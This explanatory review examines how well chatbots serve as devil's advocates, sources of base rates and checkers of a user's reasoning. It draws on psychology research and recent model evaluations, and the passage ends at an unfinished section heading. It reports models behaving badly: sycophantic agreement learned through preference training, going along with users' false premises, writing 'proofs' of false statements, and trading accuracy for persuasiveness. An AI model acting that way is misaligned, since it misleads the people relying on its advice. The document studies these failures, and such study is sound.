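# Large language models as devil's advocates and sources of base rates: how well they work and what biases they bring

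## What devil's advocates and base rates do, and how chatbots are trained

A large language model (LLM, or "model") is a computer system that developers train first to continue text and then to answer requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on these models. People use chatbots for advice on their own plans and beliefs, and some of this advice relies on two devices that psychologists and management researchers studied long before chatbots existed. One is the devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against a view whether or not they believe the objections. The other is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a relevant group, before considering the details of a particular case.

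A user who is about to open a business and is 80% sure it will succeed might ask a chatbot for three things: the strongest objections to her plan, the share of similar businesses that survive, and a check of her own reasoning. A model could do one of these tasks well and another badly. An objection can be worth hearing even if it turns out to be mistaken, but a wrong survival rate is of no use to her. Checking her reasoning means seeing whether the conclusion follows from the premises, which may be possible without knowing much about the trade.

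### Devil's advocates in human groups

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began having someone argue against each candidate for sainthood, for instance by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the Church dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited one of her fiercest critics, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to argue against her. Managers adopted the technique to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence that fits what one already believes.

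*Devil's Advocacy in Managerial Decision-Making* (Schwenk, 1984) describes an existing dispute over whether devil's advocacy works and draws on field and laboratory studies for advice on using it. Schwenk's 1990 review favoured the technique. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary, the review found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Roberto (2012) reports that, in an experiment with a murder mystery, groups did much better when one member had the job of questioning assumptions and probing the others' thinking. The task probably suits the technique, because each member in this type of puzzle holds different clues, and delaying agreement gives the group more chance to share them.

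These comparisons were between a devil's advocate and no advocate. Spirituality & Health describes two experiments that Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, ran with colleagues to test whether an assigned objector does as much good as a sincere one. In the first, people in groups of four sat with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Pretests had shown that everyone would favour a low sum. A program supplied the messages that each participant thought came from the other three. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for a high sum because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments for the high sum were the same whether the objector was sincere or assigned.

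When the participants later listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced the sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and weighed both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their initial position. Nemeth takes this as a sign that the technique backfires, but the comparison is with sincere dissent, so it doesn't show that a devil's advocate is worse than having no dissenter.

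The second experiment, which Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, tested whether a devil's advocate works better when people know she believes what she argues. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. In one condition the accomplice was a plain dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to oppose her argument, or known to match it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only the plain dissenter led participants to propose more solutions, and those solutions were also more creative. The three devil's advocate conditions did not differ on any measure. Being asked to object removed the benefit of dissent even when the advocate believed her argument and the participants knew it.

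Nemeth suggests that the same words do less when they come from a role-player because listeners know the role-player is acting, so the objections show less courage and conviction. Listeners also cannot win a role-player over, so there is no point in arguing back, a complaint she also makes in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She offered these explanations after the fact, and neither experiment tested them separately. Another reason is that sincere disagreement from a colleague who has seen the same facts is itself some evidence that the plan is weak, whereas assigned objections arrive whether the plan is weak or strong. The user with the new business would have received a list of objections from her chatbot to any plan, so only the content of those objections can be evidence against hers.

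Research on how groups look for information gives more support to the technique. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start and others contained a real minority, and the researchers separately varied whether a group used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from searching mainly for support. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), reviewing their experiments on such groups, report that a devil's advocate did reduce confirmation bias, but less than genuine dissent. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey studied groups that kept putting money into a losing option, and found less of this where members really disagreed and also used a devil's advocate. An assigned objector seems to be better than unanimity but worse than a person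 who really disagrees. It is less certain how far this applies in working organisations because, as Collins points out in *Improving deliberation*, there is less research outside the laboratory.

### Considering the opposite

A person who decides alone has no minority to listen to, but she can put the opposing case to herself. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were told to consider the opposite, and others received materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both approaches corrected bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This result is useful for writing requests to a chatbot or a person, because the instruction that comes to mind first,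 "be objective", only names a goal, while "consider the opposite" tells the reader what to do.

*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of attempts to correct biased judgment, describes a quite specific version of the question, in which people asked themselves whether they would have rated a study's quality the same way had it reached the opposite conclusion. In another version, people listed reasons why their answers to trivia questions might be wrong, and their overconfidence fell. The review offers several explanations for why this works. People may settle on a midpoint between the two possibilities, become less certain and give more moderate answers, or judge each outcome by how easily they can imagine it. If they simply settle on a midpoint, a bad objection will sway them as readily as a good one. However, in one line of experiments, an alternative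 that people found implausible had no effect, which suggests some protection against bad objections.

The gains from considering the opposite can be small. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high score for a supplier's past performance put the chance of using that supplier again at 73.5% on average, compared with 68.2% if they had first considered the opposite. Their ratings of the supplier's service hardly changed. The exercise can also backfire. In *When debiasing backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to list ways in which a past event might have turned out otherwise. People who had to list ten found it hard and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been foreseeable, presumably because they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. People who had to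 list two found it easy and showed no significant hindsight bias. A chatbot can list ten objections in seconds, which spares the user the effort. This might prevent the backfire, but it might also remove whatever benefit the effort brings, and we can't tell which from experiments in which people listed their own thoughts.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Objections give the user reasons to be less sure, but to judge how sure to be, she also needs some idea of how often businesses like hers succeed. Bayes' rule combines that figure with the details of her case, and it is easiest to follow when the numbers are written as counts.

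In a group of 1,000 people, 10 have a disease. A test detects 9 of those 10, but about 89 of the 990 people without the disease also test positive. So about 98 people test positive, and 9 of them are ill. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 9% chance of having the disease, even though the test detects 90% of cases.

The probability given to a claim before new evidence is the prior, here 1%, and the probability after it is the posterior, here about 9%. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A positive result has a probability of 90% for the ill and 9% for the healthy, which makes the ratio 10. In odds, the rule reads

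posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

so prior odds of 10 to 990 become 100 to 990, which is again about 9%. The same test can mean very different things in different populations. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, repeat an example from Germany's public health institute about rapid tests for the coronavirus. With 5 infected people in every 10,000, a positive result is right 2% of the time. With 1,000 infected in every 10,000 it is right 81.6% of the time.

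The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how strong the business owner's evidence must be to justify her estimate of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that half of comparable businesses succeed. Her prior odds are then 1 to 1, so everything she knows about her own case (her experience, the site, her savings) has to be four times as common among businesses that succeed as among those that fail. If only 30% succeed, it has to be about nine times as common. She may have evidence that strong, and whether she does is an easier question to work on than whether 80% feels right.

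People rarely reason this way unaided. Base-rate neglect means giving the base rate too little weight once case details are known. The classic demonstration is Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told one group that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, going from 30 engineers to 70 multiplies the odds that a man is an engineer by 5.44 whatever his description, so a man who gets 50% in the first group should get about 84% in the second. The average answers were 50% and 55%. One description, of a capable and well-liked man called "Dick", gave no hint of his profession, and the median answer for him was 50% in both groups. When asked about a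 man with no description, people correctly answered 30% and 70%, so they knew how to use the base rate but neglected it when given Dick's uninformative description.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, so the more a man sounds like an engineer, the more probable it seems that he is one. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, showed that this can't be the whole explanation, using a problem in which resemblance plays no part. In a city where 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a witness to a hit-and-run says that the cab was Green. Tests show that the witness gets colours right 80% of the time. Of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Green ones Green and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Blue ones Green, so the chance that the cab was Green is 12 in 29, or 41%. Across three studies with 147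 people, the median answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores the proportions of Blue and Green cabs. Bar-Hillel argues that people leave base rates out because they think them irrelevant. In one of the studies she cites, half the participants chose the statement that only the witness mattered, although the options included the correct argument for using both facts.

Professional training does not reliably correct this. Hefter and colleagues gave eight diagnostic problems to 30 physicians and 56 students, and 65% to 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem. The physicians as a group did not score significantly better than the students, though senior physicians did better than junior ones. Clarkson and Paruk (2026), in *Medical student syndrome*, asked 112 medical students to rank nine kinds of knowledge by their importance in diagnosis. Epidemiology, which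 supplies the base rates, came last. Stating problems in counts, as above, helps many people, but far from all.

Bayes' rule also takes the base rate as given, so in real decisions somebody has to choose it. A base rate comes from a group of past or similar cases, called the reference class. For a new café, this might be all new businesses in the country, all new cafés, or cafés opened in that town by people who had run one before. A narrower class resembles the plan more closely but has fewer cases, and may contain only six cafés. The outcome needs defining too, since a café can survive for five years without ever paying its owner a wage, and "succeed" in the user's 80% could mean either surviving or paying a wage. The choice of class is open to error and to wishful thinking, because an optimist can usually find a class with a high success rate. A chatbot that answers with a single percentage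 has made these choices for the user, perhaps without mentioning them.

### How developers train a chatbot

Developers begin with a very large body of text, including web pages, books and computer code. They repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. This rewards the model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Where writers state a fact often and consistently, the model tends to reproduce it. But how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. Successful founders give interviews and publish memoirs, while most founders whose businesses close after eighteen months do neither, so the training text may make new businesses look more successful than they typically are. The text probably also includes official business survival statistics, along with outdated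 copies of them and the opinions of the people who write most.

A system that only continues text makes an awkward assistant, so developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by preference training, which steers it towards answers that people prefer. Typically, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot's model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If the people choosing sometimes prefer a warm, confident answer that takes their side to a correct one that does not, the training will pass that bias on to the chatbot. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the evidence supports, which researchers have measured in many models. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such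 as mathematics and programming, where a wrong answer gets no reward, however pleasing it is. That check is not available for questions such as whether a particular café is a good idea.

### Three tests

Because errors can enter at several points, a chatbot used in this way has to pass three tests. One is accuracy. Its objections should be true and relevant, its base rates should match the records, and any flaw it points out should really be in the argument.

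The answer should also not depend on what the user seems to want. Suppose the owner writes that she is thrilled about her café and gets a survival rate of 70%, while a wary investor who asks about the same café gets 40%. At least one of these numbers is wrong, and the number changes with the person asking. A flattering answer is sometimes correct, so checking a single answer against the facts will not always reveal this problem. Detecting it requires asking the same question in different ways.

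The remaining test is whether the user reasons better afterwards. Researchers have to measure this separately, because in Nemeth's experiments identical arguments led to different thinking depending on who seemed to be making them and why. Trials of LLM devil's advocates, such as *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), therefore look at the decisions people go on to make. But a drop in the café owner's confidence from 80% to 60% is an improvement only if 60% is closer to what the evidence supports. A chatbot that lowered everyone's confidence by twenty points would harm the users whose confidence was justified.

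## Building the case against a position

To make the case against the café owner's plan, a chatbot has to identify what she is claiming, find what would make the claim false, choose which objections to give her, and word them so that she takes them seriously. Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time, often in artificial tasks, so the evidence on the whole process has to be pieced together from separate studies.

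### Identifying the claim

"Succeed" in the owner's claim could mean that the café stays open or that it pays her a wage. Quiet winters might rule out the wage without closing the café. A model that picks one meaning without telling her may refute something she never claimed. A model may also raise a fact that sounds bad but is irrelevant to her plan, such as the collapse of a restaurant chain in another city.

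Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, measured something close to this second mistake. They gave models a made-up hierarchy of categories and a conclusion about one member, then added facts about a neighbouring branch that could not affect the conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, wrongly changed its answer after 36% of these facts. GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so after fewer than 1%. The better models have little trouble judging relevance when every premise is stated, but a user who describes her plan in two casual sentences leaves most of them out.

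### Searching for what would make it false

The classic test of this skill in people is a number puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants were told that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and tried to discover the rule by proposing other triples, each of which got a yes or a no. The rule was "any three increasing numbers". Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests only triples that fit the guess, such as 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, will always get a yes and never learn that the guess is too narrow. Trying 1-2-3, which breaks the guessed rule, would reveal the mistake because it also gets a yes.

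Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of the puzzle to eleven models, counting three twice because they ran both with and without long reasoning before each answer. Each model played 80 games with various hidden rules and could test up to 45 triples per game, stating its current guess before each test. The researchers divided the number of tests that contradicted the current guess by the number that fitted it.

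Every model used more confirming tests than disconfirming ones. The ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests ranged from 0.14, or about one to seven, to 0.72. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those with higher ratios tended to find it more often. Wason had found the same pattern in people, with an average ratio of 1.79 among those whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 among the rest.

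When Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reasoned at length, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen models changed in the same directions. Reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses from the same answers. So a user can't assume that a model that reasons longer will also look harder for reasons she might be wrong.

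Two instructions borrowed from research on people did more. With "Think-in-Opposites", the model had to take one property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. With "Dual-Goal", it had to find both the hidden rule and the rule for every triple that breaks it. In the six set-ups with long reasoning, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. In the five without it, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from about 19% to 25%, while Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%, so the model seems to need some room to reason through the extra instructions.

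Jhaveri and colleagues also trained two Qwen models on their own Think-in-Opposites answers and then dropped the instruction. Both models did better on the number puzzle and on another about which objects switch on a machine. The smaller model also became better at correcting itself in mathematics. When told that an answer was wrong and given up to five more attempts, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, up from 33% before training. The larger model's gain, from 73% to 80%, could have been due to chance.

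A low ratio is not always a fault. Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that a confirming test can refute a guess when the true rule is narrower than the guess. If the café owner believes that any café on her street does well, looking at another café there is a confirming test that could easily prove her wrong. Most of the hidden rules in the experiment were broad, which favours disconfirming tests. The experiment also provided immediate feedback on every test, whereas a chatbot discussing a café can usually only suggest what to check. The lesson that carries over best is to word the question so that the model has a particular thing to construct, much as Think-in-Opposites does. For example, the owner could ask, "What would a café that failed on this street look like, and how does mine differ?"

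### Letting an objection change the conclusion

A model can find a serious objection without changing its overall judgement. The main experiment in *DERELAB* examined this. Nine models held conversations about invented things with names like "Kitylu", so they couldn't answer from memory. Each conversation began with a conclusion to judge and general rules that allow exceptions, just as birds normally fly but penguins don't. New facts then arrived one at a time. In the default reasoning part of the test, the model had to say after each fact whether the conclusion held, and whether the fact had strengthened it, weakened it or made no difference.

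In each case, the model had just accepted the conclusion, and the next fact either supported or defeated it. When the fact defeated the conclusion, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer only 3.5% of the time, 94 percentage points less often than when the fact supported it. GPT-5-mini correctly said that the defeating fact weakened the conclusion in 95.4% of cases, but got the conclusion itself right in only 20.3%. A chatbot that behaved this way might list a fatal objection to the café owner's plan, call it serious, and still endorse the plan.

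The gap varied widely. It was 9 points for Gemma-4-31B, and for Qwen3-32B it was 67 points without long reasoning and 1 point with it. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, and its gap was still 67 points. On the tasks about category hierarchies, GPT-5-mini's gap disappeared and GPT-5.1's shrank to 25 points. The order of the questions also mattered, because when the researchers asked about the effect of the new fact before asking about the conclusion, Gemma-4-31B labelled 26% of defeating facts correctly, down from 97%. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, and these figures may not apply to them.

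Real plans have no formally correct answer to compare with. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, found a way round this by using a property that any rational reasoner's beliefs must have: on average, the probability after seeing new evidence equals the probability before. The disease test from the previous section, with its prior of 1%, shows why. Of every 1,000 people, 98 test positive, 9 of them ill, and 902 test negative, 1 of them ill. Weighting each possible posterior by the chance of getting that result gives

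(98/1,000 × 9/98) + (902/1,000 × 1/902) = 10/1,000,

which is 1% again. The rises and falls cancel. If they did not, and someone could foresee that the evidence would on average raise her estimate, she would already have a reason to raise it. The café owner at 80% may expect that a month of research will probably make her slightly more confident, but only if there is also a smaller chance that it will make her much less confident.

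It follows that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a rational reasoner's change of mind from the starting belief alone. He and colleagues tested this by fitting a straight line,

change in belief = constant + M × starting belief + error,

where M, the Martingale Score, should be zero. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 90% moves upwards by 4 points more, on average, than one that starts at 50%. Whatever it leaned towards at the start, it leans towards more strongly afterwards.

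They applied the measure to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which are now old. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and rated how strongly it favoured the claim at each step. The questions were forecasts of events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept papers at a machine learning conference. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject had a positive score. The average scores were 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. These are effects per step, so they can build up over a long answer.

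Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference to the average score, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without any. This fits the weak effect that Lord, Lepper and Preston found when they told people to be fair. The researchers also had two copies of a model debate each other. None of the 18 debate scores on forecasts differed reliably from zero, but many of those on paper decisions were clearly positive, so adding an opponent doesn't always solve the problem.

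A model that never changes its mind also gets a Martingale Score of zero, so a zero doesn't prove that a model updates well. A positive score can come from a model that starts too close to 50%, for example by saying 60% when its evidence already justified 80%, and then corrects itself. That would be harmless, but the forecasts suggest it isn't the usual explanation, because scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores (the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes). At a Martingale Score of about 0.04, the forecasts were already worse than answering 50% every time. The researchers did not establish such a link for paper decisions, which they attribute to noise in acceptance decisions.

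### Choosing which objections to give

Different models choose strikingly similar objections when building a case. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates with answers to the same questions from five models from different developers. It counted a main argument as unique if no one else in the comparison group made substantially the same one in that debate. By this measure, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. A café owner who takes her plan to a second chatbot will therefore probably get much the same objections.

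In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models answered that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. Other writers argued that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, or that religious washing is a search for the sacred and has little to do with health.

The models did better when the researchers told each one to write a set of essays that differed as widely as possible. Between 45% and 82% of a model's main arguments were then unique, depending on the model, but a typical model still found only about half of the arguments that the human writers had made. All five models together found 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made. A chatbot is therefore most likely to miss an objection that only one well-placed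 person would think of, which may be the objection that matters for a particular café on a particular street.

The models' supporting points were also less varied. Even among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, against 9.1% of the models'. People more often named a specific case, such as the flood defences that failed in Hurricane Sandy, while models tended to write that "research indicates" something or to recommend a broad reform. An owner can check a specific objection, but not a vague one such as "footfall may be lower than expected".

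Preference training may be part of the cause. Kim and colleagues scored the essays with two models of the kind used in such training. The models rated essays with common arguments above essays with unique ones in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the debates.

The researchers did not measure quality or accuracy, so none of this shows that the human arguments were better. Most businesses that close probably do so for ordinary reasons, so the common objections may well be the right ones to start with. The comparison is also demanding, because editors presumably choose debate participants who will disagree. One friend of the café owner would not offer as much variety as a newspaper panel either.

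Direct ratings of quality are harder to find. In *ArgBench* (2026), three annotators rated replies by four fairly small open models to 50 posts from r/ChangeMyView. The models did slightly better at opposing the post than at supporting their opposition with good reasoning. The comparison did not include replies by people. Models may also argue better for some political positions than for others, a possibility covered in the section on slants learned from training data.

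### New points and better wording

An objection can persuade because it raises a point the listener had not considered or because it puts a familiar point well. Only a new point gives the café owner something to add to her reasoning. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tried to separate these two sources of persuasion in legal disputes.

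One study used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so that competent people could defend either side. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each party. Another 20 set-ups, which varied in model and length of reasoning, acted as judges. Each judge read the facts and one argument from each side, written by different advocates, and chose a winner. The study assigned advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if only the merits of the case had counted. In the most unequal pairing, the more persuasive advocate won between 63% and 91% of its cases, depending on the judge.

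To find out why, the researchers had the advocates write some arguments from the facts alone and others after reading a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. If strong advocates won by finding better points, the summary should have helped the weak ones catch up. The differences between advocates shrank for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. In another test, a model argued against itself, and only one side had the summary. That side won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges, with win rates from 51% to 68%, though only one result was significant by itself. The consistency across the eight combinations is weaker evidence than it appears, because the four judges seem to have read the same pairs of arguments.

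Suttle and Lillis conclude that legal content plays some part in persuasion, but they cannot say how large a part. The summary might have had only a small effect because wording matters more than content, or because the advocates had already found most of the lawyers' points unaided. The second explanation would not be surprising, since models readily find the common arguments.

The results also give some reason to doubt models as judges of arguments. Reversing the order of the two sides changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of cases, depending on the judge. Some models favoured the advocate that made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one that made fewer. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed with the model judges that GPT-5.1 was the best advocate, but the model judges ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did. The graduates' judgments are a weak standard,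 though, because the two agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. A user who asks a chatbot to weigh the objections against her own case would do well to ask twice, reversing the order the second time.

### Whether persuasive objections are true

A model can sound convincing without arguing well. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ran 192 debates between people and models on a British political topic. Members of the public compared the debaters, and a program applied rules from argumentation theory to decide who had won logically. Models dominated the public's ranking but did much worse under the formal rules, where people remained competitive. Letting models look up documents, or having several work together, widened the difference between the two rankings.

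The largest body of evidence on accuracy comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular side. The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved compared with a control group, and used another model, checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims.

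Most of the models' claims (81%) were rated accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence moved opinions more than any other strategy, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. It moved them by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops in accuracy.

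Training had a comparable effect. For open models, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced accuracy by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

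The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Once they took the total number of claims into account, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive either. People responded to the amount of information, and models that produced more of it made more mistakes. A user who wants a devil's advocate may therefore lose little by asking for three objections with a source for each instead of twenty without sources. Asking for "all the facts against this" may bring her the least reliable answer, even though it sounds like the most rigorous request. However, the models in this study were trying to win political arguments, and a chatbot asked for a fair list of risks may be more careful.

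Truth gives an argument some advantage, but mainly with listeners who already know something about the subject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which models arguing for false claims had less success with people who were already confident of the truth. With people who had little confidence either way, false claims were as persuasive as true ones. A false objection would work as well as a true one on someone who is opening her first café and asks a chatbot because she is unsure. Truth was also less of an advantage for models than for human persuaders, possibly because people find it hard to argue well for something they believe is false.

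## Finding faults in a user's reasoning

Someone who checks reasoning must sometimes report that nothing is wrong, whereas a devil's advocate objects to every plan. The café owner's reasoning could fail in three ways. It could rest on a false premise, such as a belief that rents on her street fell last year when they rose. It could contain an invalid step: "Every café that has lasted on this street has outdoor tables, and mine will have them, so mine will last." The cafés that closed may have had outdoor tables too. Or she could judge evidence badly, perhaps by treating the enthusiasm of six friends as strong evidence of demand. A checker can identify the false premise from rent records and the invalid step by logic alone, but experienced café owners might disagree about how strong the evidence from her friends is.

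### Hits and false alarms

If a test contains only flawed arguments, a model can get full marks by objecting to everything. A fair test also includes sound arguments, and records both the share of flawed arguments that the model faults (the hit rate) and the share of sound arguments that it faults (the false-alarm rate).

Suppose that 20 of 100 arguments are flawed, and that a critic catches 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly faults 40% of the sound ones. It flags 18 flawed arguments and 32 sound ones, so only 18 of its 50 flags, or 36%, are correct. As with the disease test, this follows from the likelihood ratio: a flag has a ratio of 90/40, or 2.25, which raises the odds of a flaw from 20:80 to 45:80.

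This critic is more reliable when it passes an argument than when it flags one. Only 2 of the 50 arguments it passes are flawed, so a pass cuts the chance of a flaw from 20% to 4%. The reliability of a flag also depends on how often the user's arguments are flawed. If 80 of a careless user's 100 arguments were flawed, the same critic would flag 72 of them and 8 of the sound ones, so 90% of its flags would be correct. A careful user therefore has more reason to doubt a chatbot's criticism than a careless user does, though people may not know which they are.

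### False premises

Models usually correct a false claim when it is presented alone, but they do so less often when it is part of a task. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task. The task included background, a description of the output wanted, and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they stood alone but only 10% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99% to 68%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, which did best, fell from 99% to 80%.

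These figures probably exaggerate the risk in a single request. The researchers tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim and seem to have counted a failure if the model went along with the claim in any of them. Some of the silence was also due to the instruction against comments. Still, the typical failure took only one to four tries, depending on the model.

Missing knowledge does not fully explain why the models failed to correct false claims. Chen and colleagues measured the probability that a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned to the words of each false claim. The pattern of probabilities was nearly the same whether or not the model went on to correct the claim. They then calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between when it corrected a claim and when it complied. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it wrote its answers raised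 the correction rate from 0% to 58%, so the model must have had the knowledge it needed for many of these claims.

If a café owner asks for a one-page summary for her bank and wrongly mentions in passing that rents are falling, the model may therefore repeat her mistake in better prose. She would do better to ask about the rents separately first. Every claim in the experiment was false, so it shows only how often the models caught errors, not how often they would "correct" a true claim.

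### Proofs of false statements

Any proof of a false mathematical statement must contain an invalid step. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, used this to test whether models notice when a user asks for an impossible proof. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had a model turn each one into a plausible but false statement. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined these statements and discarded any that were meaningless or too easy to recognise as false. Eleven models were asked to prove the remaining 501 statements.

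GPT-5 did best but still produced a "proof" 28.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers added in a later version, and 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Models that solved more of the original, true problems tended to write fewer false proofs. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, since it solved 65% of the originals to GPT-5's 58% but wrote false proofs more often.

On problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 went along with 21% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem, and with 47% when it could not. So when a user wants a second opinion on something hard, the model is more likely to go along with her mistake if it can't solve the problem either.

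Petrov and colleagues also asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the true opposite of each false statement. It tried to in 97.7% of cases. They take this as evidence that the request determines which side the model argues. Because the model tried to prove whichever statement it received, the result doesn't show that it knew which one was true. Asking models to check the problem before solving it helped all of them to some extent, and DeepSeek-V3.1 most, by 34 percentage points. Asking Qwen models to rate their own confidence helped little.

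All these models are now old, and AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Tests have become harder too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test in which models try to prove results that are taken from new research papers each month and altered to make them false. A model gets three points for pointing out that the statement is false and none for claiming to have proved it. The scoring also recognises a model that admits it could not complete the proof, which is already a useful warning to users.

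### Solving the problem again

A model can also expose a mistake by solving the problem itself, without reviewing anyone's reasoning. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less, and none of the answers could be guessed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, got 49 right.

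Several more of the model's answers seemed wrong at first but turned out to be right. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, which the specialists then corrected.

GPT-6 Astra had not seen the specialists' solutions, so it could not simply agree with them. It did the calculation afresh, and the disagreement showed people where to look. The café owner can use the same method. Suppose her fixed costs are £9,000 a month, she makes £3 on each customer, and her spreadsheet says she needs 100 customers a day to break even. She could give a chatbot these figures and the number of days she opens each month, but not her answer. If she opens 25 days a month, the chatbot should get 120. The two answers differ because she divided by 30 days, which she can check without trusting the chatbot.

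This method only catches mistakes that make the two answers differ. If she and the model both leave out business taxes, their figures will match and both will be wrong. Strong models also raise false alarms. When Chandra and colleagues switched off web access, GPT-6 Astra rejected two solvable problems as impossible.

### Do models invent faults when asked to find them?

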